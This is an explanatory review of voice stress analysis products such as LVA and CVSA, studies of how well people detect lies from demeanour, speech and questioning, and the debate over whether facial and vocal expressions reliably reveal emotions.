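The Israeli company Nemesysco says that its product, layered voice analysis (LVA), does not use tremors. According to the company, brain events leave traces in speech, from which the software can infer stress, excitement and deception. Ado Tech's *About Layered Voice Analysis (LVA™)*, a vendor's guide, says that LVA examines "uncontrollable properties of the voice" and is therefore unaffected by culture, gender, age or language.

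Eriksson and Lacerda examined the program code in Nemesysco's patent. A digital recording is a series of numbers, or samples, that give the sound pressure at successive instants. The program counts two patterns in them:

- A "thorn" is three samples in a row of which the middle one is higher than both others, or lower than both.
- A "plateau" is a run of samples that differ from each other by less than a set amount.

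The operator first records neutral speech as a baseline. The program then compares the number of thorns and the number and length of plateaus in later answers with that baseline. It converts the differences into labels, such as "emotional stress" for the average number of thorns and "thinking level" for the average length of a plateau. In the patent, a final score of 50 to 60 suggests sarcasm or humour, 60 to 130 truthfulness, 130 to 170 exaggeration, and above 170 a lie.

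The counts depend heavily on how the sound was recorded. Sampling the same voice more often makes the steps between samples smaller, so more of them count as flat. Eriksson and Lacerda also found nothing in the patent to justify the labels. They recreated the calculations and ran them on an interview with a Swedish politician, which came out as untruthful with low stress. When they swapped the labels, the same interview came out as truthful with high stress, which sounded just as plausible.

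This shows that Nemesysco gave no reason to connect thorns with emotion. The counts could still carry some information, because a tense voice has a different waveform from a relaxed one. Only a test on known lies can show how much of that difference the counts capture.

### The test in an Oklahoma jail

Damphousse, Pointon and colleagues (2007), in *Assessing the Validity of Voice Stress Analysis Tools in a Jail Setting*, ran such a test with both CVSA and LVA. They asked 319 men who had recently been arrested in Oklahoma County whether they had used marijuana in the past 30 days, or cocaine, heroin, methamphetamine or PCP in the past 72 hours. Each man then gave a urine sample. This design addresses the complaint that people who lie in laboratory studies have nothing to fear, and the urine samples provide ground truth that doesn't depend on a confession.

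The software flagged an average of 15% of the deceptive answers and 8.5% of the truthful ones across the two programs and five drugs. LVA flagged 21% of the deceptive answers and 5% of the truthful ones, while CVSA flagged 8% of the deceptive answers and 10% of the truthful ones. The National Institute of Justice, the US agency that funded the study, put the overall accuracy at about 50% in *Voice Stress Analysis* (2008) and compared it to flipping a coin.

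The researchers also pooled all the answers and had trainers from the two companies interpret the output independently. The pooled rates differ from the averages above, partly because the averages weight every drug equally, even one that very few people lied about.

| Program | Who read the output | Deceptive answers flagged | Truthful answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSA | Research team | 16 of 81 (20%) | 78 of 763 (10%) |
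| CVSA | Company expert | 7 of 36 (19%) | 102 of 379 (27%) |
| LVA | Research team | 10 of 67 (15%) | 32 of 667 (5%) |
| LVA | Company experts | 3 of 68 (4%) | 45 of 668 (7%) |

The research team's own readings look somewhat better than chance, since they flagged deceptive answers two to three times as often as truthful ones. But the companies' experts flagged truthful answers more often than deceptive ones. If the software had picked up a real signal, the experts should have seen it at least as well. The research team may have done better because they had interviewed the men, and what they saw and heard influenced how they read unclear graphs. The CVSA expert also declined to judge about half of the output because of poor recordings.

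Even the best result in the table would be of little use to the police. Of the 42 answers that the research team flagged as deceptive using LVA, 32 were truthful. The team's judgements were right 87% of the time, but someone who called every answer truthful would have been right 91% of the time.

In *Evaluation of the NITV CVSA* (2008), Hollien, Harnsberger and colleagues had 24 men and 24 women make sharply derogatory statements on an issue they felt strongly about, and used electric shocks to produce stress. Analysts then ran the recordings through the CVSA without knowing which were which. Hollien and Harnsberger had reported in 2006 that neither CVSA nor LVA responded to deception, or even to stress.

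### Believing that the machine works

The men in the jail had been told that a computer program would detect deceptive answers. Only 14% of those who had used a drug lied about it, compared with 40% in the same researchers' 2003 survey at the same jail, which didn't use the software. People become more honest when they think a machine can expose them, whether or not it can. Psychologists call this the bogus pipeline effect.

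The comparison is suggestive, but the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two conditions. The earlier survey questioned different men and took 20 minutes instead of 5. The men in both surveys knew that a urine test would follow, so any effect of the software came on top of a real threat of being caught. The difference also varied widely by drug. Among marijuana users, 33% lied in the earlier survey and 11% in the later one, but among cocaine users the shares were 52% and 46%.

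The National Institute of Justice notes that the effect may fade as people learn how inaccurate the software is. It also mentions reports of false confessions in investigations that used the software. An innocent person who believes the software works may see little point in continuing to deny an accusation once it has indicated a lie.

### The vendors' replies and the legal threat

Vendors complained that both research teams had not followed proper procedures. Eriksson and Lacerda answer that the teams had taken the vendors' own training and discussed the procedures with them beforehand. In the jail study, officials from both companies had approved the questions and test formats.

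Nemesysco also complained about Eriksson and Lacerda's article to the publisher, Equinox, which removed the article from its website in late 2008. In a note above the abstract, Equinox accepted that the journal should have invited the company to comment before publication, and promised to print a letter with Nemesysco's objections. The Local (2009) reported that the company also threatened to sue the two professors if they kept publishing on the subject. Lacerda said that Nemesysco had offered no counter-arguments and was trying to silence them, and that the threat had led to many requests for copies.

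Nemesysco later described the article as withdrawn. The campaign website AntiPolygraph.org replied in its *Nemesysco Controversy Roundup* that the journal had never retracted it and had only removed the online copy. Nemesysco's founder, Amir Liberman, called the article a personal attack, according to Physics Today's *Voice analyzer paper sparks lawsuit threat* (2009). He had some grounds, since the article includes a section on his qualifications and Lacerda himself described its tone as provocative, but that has no bearing on whether the software works.

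In a fuller reply in Speech Technology's *LVA*, Liberman said the critics had never used the real product and had reconstructed it from old patents. Eriksson and Lacerda had anticipated this objection, noting that the company's documents referred to the patent and that its correspondence with the Florida researchers matched the code. Liberman also said a true lie detector is impossible because lying has no single set of feelings to measure. This agrees with most of the research, but one of his American distributors claimed 95% accuracy in the same article.

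The best evidence for LVA comes from finance. Researchers at Duke University applied software based on it to recordings of chief executives discussing their results. Executives whose voices scored higher for "dissonance" were more likely to lead companies that later had to correct irregularities in their accounts. This average difference does not show that the software can judge a single statement, and NPR reported that the researchers told readers they could not document how it worked. *Vocal Analysis Software for Security Screening* points out that most tests of newer voice software had examined only its built-in verdicts, which were no better than chance. The underlying measurements might still be useful if analysed differently.

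NITV cites a study of real criminal cases that put the CVSA's accuracy at 98%, according to European Business Magazine's *Newest Study Finds the Computer Voice Stress Analyzer® to Be 98% Accurate*. Accuracy in real cases is hard to establish. If researchers count a result as correct when the suspect confesses after failing the test, they will miss guilty people who passed and wrongly count innocent people who confessed under pressure as guilty. NITV's other evidence is a 2012 study, but AntiPolygraph.org reports in *NITV Falsely Claims Peer-Reviewed Study Shows CVSA Is Highly Accurate* that the study tested a different company's device. NITV now scores answers with machine learning, according to Police Magazine, so the results from the Oklahoma jail may not fully apply to the current version, though better scoring would help only if the device measures something related to lying.

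Stress may not strongly affect even the audible voice. *The Fundamental Frequency of Voice as a Potential Stress Biomarker* (de Lacerda Veiga, Almeida and colleagues, 2025) pooled ten studies that recorded people before and after a stressful experience. Pitch rose by 0.55 standard deviations, but correcting for publication bias reduced the estimate to 0.17, with a margin of error that included zero. None of the studies concerned lying. *Development of an objective early detection model for depressive symptoms* (2025) used LVA for another purpose, predicting which call-centre operators would report symptoms of depression.

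## How well do people detect lies by watching and listening?

People without training or equipment are right about 54% of the time when they judge whether a stranger is lying, compared with 50% for guessing. This figure comes from *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), which pooled 206 studies with 24,483 judges. In a typical study, 41 people each judged 16 speakers who talked for about 50 seconds, and half of the statements were lies.

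The judges recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies. They called about 57% of all statements true, a tendency called truth bias. Anyone who leans that way will get more truths right and more lies wrong, so the gap doesn't mean that people have a talent for recognising honesty. Wright, Berry and Bird (2013) point out in *Deceptively simple* that truth bias can also inflate accuracy in a test with more truths than lies.

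Accuracy varied little between studies. Fewer than one in seven groups of judges averaged above 60%, and the best group averaged 73%. The extreme averages came from groups that had made few judgements, so Bond and DePaulo attributed them mostly to chance.

Bond and DePaulo also estimate that lies and truths seem an average of 0.24 standard deviations apart to a judge, which corresponds to 55% accuracy under the formula Φ(d/2). An observer who used only the pitch of the voice, with the ideal cut-off, would do about as well. Bond and DePaulo also report a d of about 0.40 for the judges' ability, which looks higher than 54% accuracy would suggest, but the formula doesn't fit this d because they scaled it by how much judges differ from one another.

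Some evidence supports Ekman's advice to compare people's behaviour with how they usually behave. In 21 comparisons, judges who had some exposure to the speaker before were right 56% of the time, against 52% for judges who had none.

### Does hearing the speaker help?

Bond and DePaulo compared studies in which judges only saw, only heard, or both saw and heard the speaker. Their adjusted figures account for other differences between the studies, such as how motivated the speakers were.

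| What judges had | Accuracy | Accuracy, adjusted | Statements judged true, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture only | 50.5% | 50.4% | 52.2% |
| Sound only | 53.0% | 53.8% | 63.4% |
| Picture and sound | 54.0% | 54.0% | 56.2% |

Later articles often give much higher accuracy for sound. Vrij and Fisher, for example, cite Bond and DePaulo for accuracies of 52% from the picture, 63% from sound and 56% from both. Those numbers match the last column of the table, which shows how often judges believed the speaker, not how often they were right. Sound improves accuracy over the picture alone by about three percentage points, not eleven.

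Judges who could only see the speaker did almost no better than guessing, whether they saw the face, the body or both. Judges watching silent video believed 54% of the statements from speakers with no special reason to want to be believed, but only 47% from speakers who had one. Bond and DePaulo argue that people who are afraid of being disbelieved come to look like the popular picture of a liar, whether or not they are lying. Judges who disbelieve a truthful speaker for this reason are making the Othello error. Motivation made no significant difference to how truthful people sounded.

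Most of the benefit of hearing a speaker seems to come from the words rather than the tone of voice. In ten comparisons, judges who read a transcript, which keeps the words but removes the voice, did better than judges who watched silent video. Their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of judges who heard the speaker. Tone could still make a small contribution, which ten comparisons may be too few to detect.

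Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026), in *I Told You So!*, tested this again with 246 people. Each judged eight accounts of a bad experience, half of them invented, as a video, a sound recording or a transcript. Accuracy averaged 47% for video, 50% for sound and 49% for transcripts, with no significant difference. The participants also said which verbal cues they thought liars used more or less often than truth-tellers. Those whose beliefs agreed better with the research rated true accounts as slightly more credible, but did no better at spotting lies. Concentrating on the words of a short account is evidently not enough to detect lies when nobody questions the speaker.

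### Wrong cues or weak ones?

People might be bad at detecting lies because they rely on the wrong cues, such as whether the speaker looks away. Or they might rely on roughly the right cues but still do badly because liars and truth tellers behave so alike. Teaching people better cues would probably help a great deal only if the first explanation is right.

In their 2011 analysis, Hartwig and Bond separated the two with the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed to study judgements made from uncertain signs. It works in three steps:

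1. Combine several cues into an equation that predicts which statements are lies. The correlation between its predictions and the truth shows how much information the behaviour contains. Across 59 samples it was 0.36.
2. Use the same kinds of cue to predict which statements observers will call lies. Across 30 samples this correlation was 0.63, so observers' verdicts are easier to predict than lies are.
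3. Correlate the two sets of predictions. The result, G, would be 1 if observers combined the cues in the same way as the best equation, and 0 if their use of the cues had nothing to do with lying.

If the errors of the two equations are unrelated, observers' accuracy, also expressed as a correlation, is the product of the three numbers:

0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

G is already close to 1. Even if teaching observers the right cues raised it to exactly 1, accuracy would rise only from 0.21 to 0.23. In lens-model studies of other subjects, the cues predict the right answer with an average correlation of 0.80. If cues predicted lies that well, observers could reach an accuracy of 0.47 without changing how they judge.

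Hartwig and Bond also compared 57 cues directly and found that the more strongly a cue was related to lying, the more strongly it tended to be related to being judged a liar (a correlation of 0.59). Where the two relationships differed significantly, observers had given the cue too much weight, and they never read a valid cue backwards. People seem not to know what they base their judgements on. Eye contact, the cue they talk about most, was only weakly related to their verdicts (−0.15), while they were much more inclined to disbelieve people who seemed incompetent (0.59) or whose stories were implausible.

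The figure of 0.93 for G is a rough estimate. Hartwig and Bond calculated it, rather than measuring it directly, by dividing the typical accuracy by the other two numbers, which came from different studies. The accuracy figure of 0.21 was converted from a d that Bond and DePaulo had scaled by differences between judges, so it isn't quite the correlation the equation needs. And if the errors of the two equations are related to the extent found in other fields, G falls to between 0.73 and 0.86. The behaviour itself, at 0.36, would still limit accuracy the most.

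That is an average, and people can still be badly misled in a particular setting. Across 25 samples that measured both kinds of cue, the match between them ranged from −0.68 to 0.97. It was poor in the second ferry experiment, where the smugglers looked calmer than the innocent passengers. Observers tended to pick out the nervous-looking passengers and were right only 39% of the time.

### Professionals and training

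Police officers, judges, psychiatrists and others who deal with lies at work did no better than laypeople when Bond and DePaulo compared them on the same statements. In *Why Professionals Fail to Catch Liars and How They Can Improve*, Vrij reports that professionals averaged 55% accuracy across ten studies and were often more confident than laypeople. One exception is a 1991 experiment by Ekman and Maureen O'Sullivan, in which members of the US Secret Service scored 64%, police officers 56% and students 53%.

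Researchers also disagree about whether a few people are exceptionally good at detecting lies. Some people will score high by chance. If 200 people guessed whether each of ten statements was true, about 11 would get at least eight right. Retesting the high scorers helps rule out luck. Gary Bond, a different researcher from Charles Bond, identified two correctional officers who scored over 80% on statements by paroled felons and 90% in a second assessment, apparently from nonverbal cues. This is some evidence of real skill, but results from two people can't show how common it is or whether it would carry over to other speakers.

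Critics often object that these tests ask professionals to judge students telling unimportant lies. In *Detecting true lies*, Mann, Vrij and Bull (2004) instead showed 99 British police officers 54 truths and lies told by real suspects in the recorded interviews that Vrij and Fisher cite. The officers were right 65% of the time.

This is well above the usual figure, but the officers were still wrong in about one judgement in three. The researchers did not show the same clips to laypeople, so the result could reflect the officers' experience or clips that were easier to judge. Officers who mentioned cues in the suspect's story tended to do better, while those who mentioned gaze and fidgeting did worse. Officers whose beliefs agreed more with the cues in police manuals were less accurate. Confidence was not significantly related to accuracy.

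Training helps a little. Hauch, Sporer and colleagues (2016), in *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?*, pooled 30 studies that compared trained judges with untrained ones and found an average gain of 0.33 standard deviations over all types of training. In a test of 16 statements, where luck alone gives scores a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points, that would be a gain of about four percentage points. Training in verbal content had larger effects than training in visual cues, vocal cues or a mixture, which all had small effects. Telling people whether their judgements were correct also had a small effect.

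Training improved judges' accuracy on lies (0.42) but had little effect on their accuracy on truths (0.06). If it had only made them more suspicious, they would have got more truths wrong, so it probably taught them something. But part of the gain may have come from judges paying closer attention. In a 2005 experiment by Levine and colleagues, training in made-up cues improved performance slightly, as did training in real ones. Training can also do harm. Vrij and Fisher cite an experiment in which observers who had learned the visual cues in a leading interrogation manual did worse than untrained observers.

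### Truth-default theory

Levine's truth-default theory explains truth bias as a habit. It holds that people normally believe a statement without considering whether it is honest, and become suspicious only when something prompts them, such as an obvious motive to lie, a conflict with known facts or a warning from someone else. Since most statements are honest, this habit usually leads to the right judgment, but Levine told Medical Xpress (2014) that it also leaves people "vulnerable to occasional deceit".

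The theory also makes accuracy depend on the base rate. If a share b of statements are lies, and people recognise 61% of truths and 47% of lies, then:

accuracy = 0.61(1 − b) + 0.47b

Overall accuracy would be 54% if half the statements were lies, and about 60% if one in ten were. But in the second case, someone who believed every statement would be right 90% of the time. People who look for lies in a mostly honest setting can therefore make more mistakes than people who never suspect one.

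Truth bias could also reflect the social consequences of accusing someone of lying, according to ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016). Bond and DePaulo similarly think that people are reluctant to call a statement a lie because it implies that the speaker is a liar. On these accounts, people may have doubts but not voice them, whereas Levine expects that they usually have none. In five studies, people judged their own conversation partners to be more truthful than onlookers did. Both explanations fit this result, because accusing a partner is more awkward and a conversation leaves little attention for doubt.

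In laboratory tests of the theory, asking people to judge whether a statement is a lie raises a suspicion that, according to the theory, is normally absent. Bond and DePaulo therefore suspect that the experiments understate how trusting people are in daily life.

If demeanour reveals so little, people must discover lies in other ways. Bond and DePaulo cite a 2002 study in which Park, Levine and colleagues asked people how they had discovered a lie. Respondents rarely mentioned the liar's behaviour at the time. Most had found out days, weeks or months later, from physical evidence or from other people, neither of which is available in a typical lie-detection experiment.

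### Asking better questions

Most experiments also don't let the judge ask questions. Levine, Clare and colleagues (2014), in *Expertise in Deception Detection Involves Actively Prompting Diagnostic Information*, let experts question people who had been given a chance to cheat. One expert judged all 33 interviewees correctly. ScienceBlog reports that five US federal agents then questioned people however they liked, for 3 to 17 minutes, and were right in 87 of 89 interviews (98%). Non-experts who watched the recordings were right 79% of the time for the first expert's interviews and 94% for the agents' interviews.

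The watchers had no special training, yet they did far better than the usual 54%, which suggests that the questions had drawn out useful answers. However, a confession would also have made their task easy, so we can learn little from results like these about how well people judge someone who keeps denying the accusation.

Confessions can make lie-detection accuracy hard to interpret. In *Police officers' ability to detect lies within a deception paradigm*, 11 experienced officers interviewed 234 men, some of whom had cheated in a problem-solving task, and classified over 90% of them correctly. But 74 of the men admitted cheating, and the officers classified 87.5% of the other 160 correctly. Even the lower figure is hard to compare with 54%, because confessions remove guilty people from the group. If half of the 234 had cheated and nobody confessed falsely, 117 of the remaining 160 would be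 innocent, and an officer who believed all 160 denials would be right 73% of the time.

Letting people ask their own questions does not by itself make them good at detecting lies. In another experiment, police officers interrogated students playing guilty or innocent suspects however they chose, and did no better than chance. Officers who watched the recordings did no better either. Vrij also warns that people tend to believe someone more after questioning them, because they expect questions to expose a liar and take the absence of obvious signs as evidence of honesty. Accuracy also depends on the kind of question. South Korean students who watched interviews with Americans were right about 30% of the time after some kinds of question and up to 65% after others.

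The simplest useful question is one whose answer the interviewer can check. Vrij describes a murder suspect who gave detectives a detailed account of visiting a village market on the afternoon in question. The detectives knew the market had been cancelled that day, so they didn't have to interpret the suspect's face or voice, and even a skilled actor could not have convinced them.

Interviewers who have evidence can detect lies better by disclosing it late. Hartwig and Bond describe a 2005 mock theft in which every participant touched a briefcase and the liars also stole a wallet from it. When the interviewer began by revealing that their fingerprints were on the briefcase, liars and truth tellers both gave plausible reasons, such as having moved it while looking for something, and observers couldn't tell them apart. When the interviewer didn't mention the fingerprints and asked whether they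 had touched a briefcase, liars often contradicted the evidence by denying they had gone near it. Social Science Space's *Putting the detective work in lie detection* (2015) gives an accuracy of 85% for this strategy, compared with up to 77% for expert questioning more generally.

Late disclosure works only if the interviewer has evidence and the suspect doesn't know it. A liar who expects the interviewer to have fingerprints can admit touching the briefcase and deny only the theft. An innocent person who has forgotten touching it may also contradict the evidence, so the interviewer still has to find out why the contradiction occurred.

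Other methods make lying harder. In a 2008 experiment, Vrij and colleagues asked some people to tell their story in reverse order, on the theory that liars would have less mental capacity to spare. This made the differences between liars and truth tellers clearer, and observers judged the reversed accounts more accurately than those told forwards. Interviewers can also use memory prompts, such as requests for specific details, which help honest people recall more and force liars to invent more.

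These methods improve verbal cues more than cues from demeanour, and Luke's doubts about publication bias apply to verbal cues too. An honest person with a poor memory, or one speaking a second language, may struggle to tell a story backwards. Vrij has discussed whether the approach is too lenient on suspects and whether lie-detection tools should have clear decision rules. Without such rules, interviewers must judge by impression how much hesitation or missing detail is enough to disbelieve someone.

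## Do faces and voices reliably show what a person feels?

Ekman's theory of leakage assumes that each strong emotion has its own look or sound, so anyone who notices a trace of it can tell what the person feels. Psychologists have argued about this assumption for decades, mostly without reference to lying. Tcherkassof and Dupré (2020), in *The emotion–facial expression link*, point out that several developers of emotion-recognition software have taken it for granted. The argument depends on the difference between felt emotion, which is what a person actually feels, and perceived emotion, which is what observers think the person feels.

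### Three accounts of expression

According to basic emotion theory, humans evolved a set of emotions, some with characteristic expressions that people widely recognise. Ekman developed the theory, and psychologists such as Dacher Keltner and Alan Cowen have since revised it. The Facial Action Coding System numbers visible facial movements as action units (AUs). The expected face for anger combines lowered brows (AU4), raised upper eyelids (AU5), tightened eyelids (AU7) and tightened lips (AU23). The expected face for happiness combines raised cheeks (AU6) with raised lip corners (AU12).

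Basic emotion theorists expect the expression of an emotion such as anger to vary somewhat around a typical face. They attribute larger departures to other influences, such as social rules about which feelings one may show. For example, an employee who is furious with a manager may smile because scowling would be unwise. In Emotion Researcher's *Keltner and Cordaro vs. Fridlund vs. Russell*, Keltner and Daniel Cordaro also accept that some emotions have no distinct facial expression, and they count voice, gaze, posture and touch as part of the signal. *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* gives jealousy, envy and regret as examples of emotions without a distinct facial expression. It attributes the difference to whether showing the emotion benefited our ancestors. For example, parents who showed fear of a dangerous animal could warn their children.

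Constructionists, the best known of whom is Lisa Feldman Barrett of Northeastern University, think that the word "anger" covers a varied collection of episodes. In their view, the brain constructs each episode from bodily sensations, past experience and the situation, using learned concepts. An angry person may scowl, laugh or sit very still, depending on what would help at that moment. Barrett would call the employee's smile an expression of anger in that situation, whereas Ekman would say it hides the real expression.

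The psychologist Alan Fridlund proposed a third view, that facial displays tell other people what someone is likely to do or wants them to do. On this view, a scowl warns others to back off and a smile invites them to be friendly, whatever the person feels. In a 1991 experiment, Fridlund had volunteers watch a pleasant film alone, with a friend, or alone while believing that a friend was watching it in another room. They smiled more in both conditions involving a friend, but did not report feeling happier. This is good evidence that even an imagined audience affects smiling. It doesn't show that feelings have no effect, since all the volunteers were enjoying the same film.

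All three accounts are hard to refute. If an angry person doesn't scowl, a basic emotion theorist can attribute this to social rules, and a constructionist can attribute it to context. If a person smiles alone, Fridlund can say that they are imagining company. Each account becomes testable only if its supporters predict beforehand who will make which face in which situation. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), a long review of the evidence, notes that researchers rarely make such predictions. Most experiments only test whether the expected face appears more often than chance.

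Some researchers have tried to combine the first two accounts. In *Basic Emotions or Constructed Emotions* (2023), van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger suggested that basic emotion theory explains states of the body, while constructionism explains conscious feelings. Barrett and other constructionists rejected that division in *The Theory of Constructed Emotion: More Than a Feeling* (2025).

### Why agreement between observers is not enough

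To find out whether a face reveals an emotion, researchers need to answer three separate questions:

- **Reliability:** how often do people who feel the emotion make the expected face?
- **Specificity:** does the face occur mainly with that emotion, or with many other states too?
- **Agreement:** do observers give the face the same label?

Most of the famous evidence concerns whether people agree on what emotion a face shows. In 1971, Ekman and Friesen reported a study of the Fore people of Papua New Guinea, who had little contact with outsiders and had seen no films. The researchers told each person a short story, such as one about a man whose child had died, and asked which of several photographs matched it. The Fore usually chose the expected face, though they did not distinguish fear from surprise.

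However, the method helps people agree. Someone choosing from a few options can rule out those that clearly don't fit, and a story supplies context that a bare face lacks. Maria Gendron and colleagues (2014), in *Perceptions of Emotion From Facial Expressions Are Not Culturally Universal*, asked Himba people in Namibia to sort photographs of posed faces into piles without any emotion labels. The Himba put most of the smiling faces together but did not sort the others into the expected piles for anger, sadness and disgust. Their sorting came closer to the expected piles when the researchers named the emotions first.

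The photographs in such studies usually show people posing. Ordinary faces may look quite different, and infants seldom see faces like the posed ones, according to KU News' *Babies rarely see exaggerated facial expressions used in emotion research*.

Even perfect agreement among observers would not answer the other two questions. Suppose a person is angry in 100 out of 1,000 moments and scowls in 35 of those 100. The person also scowls in 10% of the other 900 moments, perhaps because of bright sunlight or a difficult crossword, which adds 90 scowls without anger. Observers who call every scowl angry would all agree, but they would be right about only 35 of 125 scowls, or 28%. If the person scowled in only 2% of the other 900 moments, the observers would be right about 66% of the scowls. In either case, they would miss 65 of the 100 angry moments.

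### How often do people make the expected face?

The 35 scowls in this example match an estimate Barrett has often used. In the Pocket essay *Facial expressions do not reveal emotions*, Barrett writes that people in urban cultures scowl in about 35% of episodes of anger, according to meta-analyses. That figure includes partial scowls, so complete scowls must be rarer.

The 2019 review took its averages from a meta-analysis by Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols, which covered 76 studies and 4,487 participants. In most of the studies, researchers showed people something intended to arouse an emotion and recorded their faces. The expected expression appeared in 22% of emotional episodes on average, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. The strength of the expression correlated with the measured strength of the emotion at 0.31 on average. Barrett and colleagues classed this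 as weak reliability and concluded that a scowl is one expression of anger among several.

Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, found the complete predicted expression in about 13% of cases, and a complete or partial one in 23%. The correlation between the strength of the reported emotion and the strength of the expression averaged 0.30. The link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise. They concluded that the six classic emotions (happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, fear and surprise) do not reliably occur with their predicted faces.

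Witkower, Rule and Tracy draw the opposite conclusion from the same numbers in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023). They point out that the association is stronger than about three-quarters of the pooled effects reported in social and personality psychology, and up to one and a half times as large as a typical effect in social psychology. They also object that Durán and Fernández-Dols's meta-analysis left out studies that followed the same person over time. Such studies avoid the problem that someone with a very mobile face may look happier than a reserved friend who feels just as happy. They add that the main analysis of happiness left out studies of amusement, which often makes people laugh.

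The two sides are partly answering different questions. A correlation of 0.30 is respectable evidence that feelings and faces are connected, but it is little help in judging one person. Suppose that both measures are normally distributed, and an observer sees two strangers, one of whom has the stronger expression. That person would also have the stronger feeling about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The studies that Witkower and colleagues want to include might raise this figure, but partly by using information about how a person's face usually behaves, which an observer doesn't have for a stranger.

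Laboratory emotions may also be too mild to produce a full expression. A short film clip rarely makes anyone as angry as a family quarrel does, so the 13% and 35% figures may not hold outside the laboratory. But stronger emotions also give people more reason to control their faces, so the expected expressions wouldn't necessarily be much more common.

Specificity has received less attention. Barrett and colleagues could not calculate an average for it because most studies don't report how often the expected face appears when the emotion is absent. Some expressions clearly do appear without the emotion they are thought to show. People who aren't happy can deliberately make a Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes, even though many people regard it as a sign of genuine happiness. Barrett writes in Scientific American that people also scowl when they are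 concentrating or have gas.

Even professional actors often do not use the stereotypical expression for an emotion when they portray it. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios covering 13 kinds of emotion. The actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderate reliability and specificity. People also judged the emotions in the photographs differently when they read the scenario than when they saw only the face. The actors were performing the emotions rather than feeling them, so the study mainly shows how much convincing portrayals can vary.

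Researchers also have no sure way of knowing what someone feels. Most ask the participants, who may not recognise their own feelings or may describe them in different terms. Some infer the emotion from the situation, for example by assuming that a snake causes fear. No known pattern in the brain or body reliably identifies an emotion. In anger, for instance, sweating may increase, decrease or stay the same. Errors in measuring emotion usually lower the measured correlation between emotion and facial expression, so the true correlation could be somewhat higher than 0.30.

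### What six million videos can show

Laboratory studies are small and artificial, so for *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, Cowen, Keltner and researchers at Google studied faces in public videos. They used one set of neural networks to classify expressions in 6 million videos from 144 countries, and others to classify the context, such as a wedding or a sporting competition. They then measured which expressions tended to occur in which contexts.

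Each of the 16 types of expression had its own pattern of contexts, and these patterns were 70% the same across 12 regions of the world. This is some of the best evidence that facial expressions are not mostly arbitrary local habits. The 70% is the similarity between the regions' average patterns, not the share of people at a wedding who made the same face or how often a face revealed the person's feeling.

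Nobody asked the people in the videos what they felt. A wedding guest may smile out of joy, politeness or awareness of the camera, and the network would classify all three smiles alike. The results therefore fit Fridlund's view about as well as Keltner's, since people at weddings and sports matches are also expected to send particular signals to others. People also choose what to film and post, so a wedding's dull or awkward moments are less likely to appear online.

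According to ZME Science, English speakers in India labelled the training examples by matching faces to English emotion words. Barrett objected that they could choose only from the labels they were given, so they couldn't say that a face showed something other than an emotion. A network trained on their answers learns how those people interpret faces, and then applies that interpretation to everyone from Brazil to Japan. This doesn't invalidate the similarities between regions, because the network used the same labels everywhere and could still have found that their contexts differed. But "triumph" in the results names a facial pattern, and might not describe what the person felt.

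In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, Cowen's group analysed 45,231 videos of people in North America, Europe and Japan reacting to emotional clips. Unlike the people in the online videos, these participants reported what they felt, so the study is stronger evidence of a link between expression and felt emotion. The researchers identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguished between reported experiences, more than the six classic emotions would suggest. However, such a large sample can reveal links that are real on average but too weak to show what one viewer is feeling.

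By contrast, in *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, Brooks, Kim and colleagues (2024) studied whether people in different cultures agree on what expressions mean. They asked 5,833 people in six countries to imitate faces from photographs and rate the meaning of each expression, in their own language, using 48 emotions and mental states. They found 28 distinct dimensions of meaning. Some of the researchers, including Cowen, worked for Hume AI, which sells software for analysing expressions, and so had a commercial interest in the subject.

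### What does the voice convey?

The voice raises the same three questions. Excitement and tension change breathing and tighten the muscles of the throat, which affects how high, loud and fast a person speaks. Patrik Juslin and Petri Laukka (2003), in *Communication of Emotions in Vocal Expression and Music Performance*, reviewed 104 studies of emotion in the voice and described these typical patterns:

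| Emotion | Speed | Loudness | Pitch | Variation in pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | Fast | High | High | Large |
| Happiness | Fast | Medium to high | High | Large |
| Fear | Fast | Low, except in panic | High | Small |
| Sadness | Slow | Low | Low | Small |

Speed, pitch and loudness separate sadness from the other three fairly well, because sad speakers usually have low arousal, meaning they are less physically activated. But anger and happiness are almost the same on these measures, although they are opposite kinds of feeling. To tell them apart, a listener needs subtler qualities, such as harshness or the exact rise and fall of a phrase, and usually the words too.

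The pooled studies of stress by de Lacerda Veiga and colleagues suggest that pitch is an imperfect guide even to arousal. Speakers also raise their voices on a bad phone line and talk faster when they are short of time. The two camps agree that neither facial movements nor vocal cues have a "one-to-one correspondence" with every experience of an emotion, as Keltner and Cordaro write in a passage that Barrett and colleagues quote.

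Listeners do much better than chance at naming the emotion an actor's voice is meant to convey. In *Emotion Inferences from Vocal Expression Correlate Across Languages and Cultures*, Klaus Scherer, Rainer Banse and Harald Wallbott (2001) had German actors speak meaningless sentences in an angry, sad, frightened, joyful or neutral voice. Listeners in nine countries chose the intended emotion 66% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Average accuracy ranged from 74% in Germany to 52% in Indonesia. People can evidently recognize some vocal expressions of emotion across languages, though familiarity with the language also helps.

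People may recognise emotion across cultures more easily from laughs, screams and other wordless sounds than from speech. In 2010, Disa Sauter, Ekman and colleagues had Himba and British listeners hear a short story and choose which of two such sounds fitted it. Both groups matched the other group's sounds for the classic emotions more often than chance, but did less well with sounds of triumph, relief and sensual pleasure. As with the Fore, the stories and the limited choice made the task easier.

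These experiments measure whether listeners can tell what a speaker was trying to convey. An actor who has to sound angry in one short sentence will choose a voice that listeners are likely to recognise, and researchers often discard recordings that listeners find unclear. Someone who is annoyed at work may not want to sound annoyed, and may also be tired, amused or worried. Listeners' accuracy with actors is therefore a poor estimate of their accuracy with ordinary speech.

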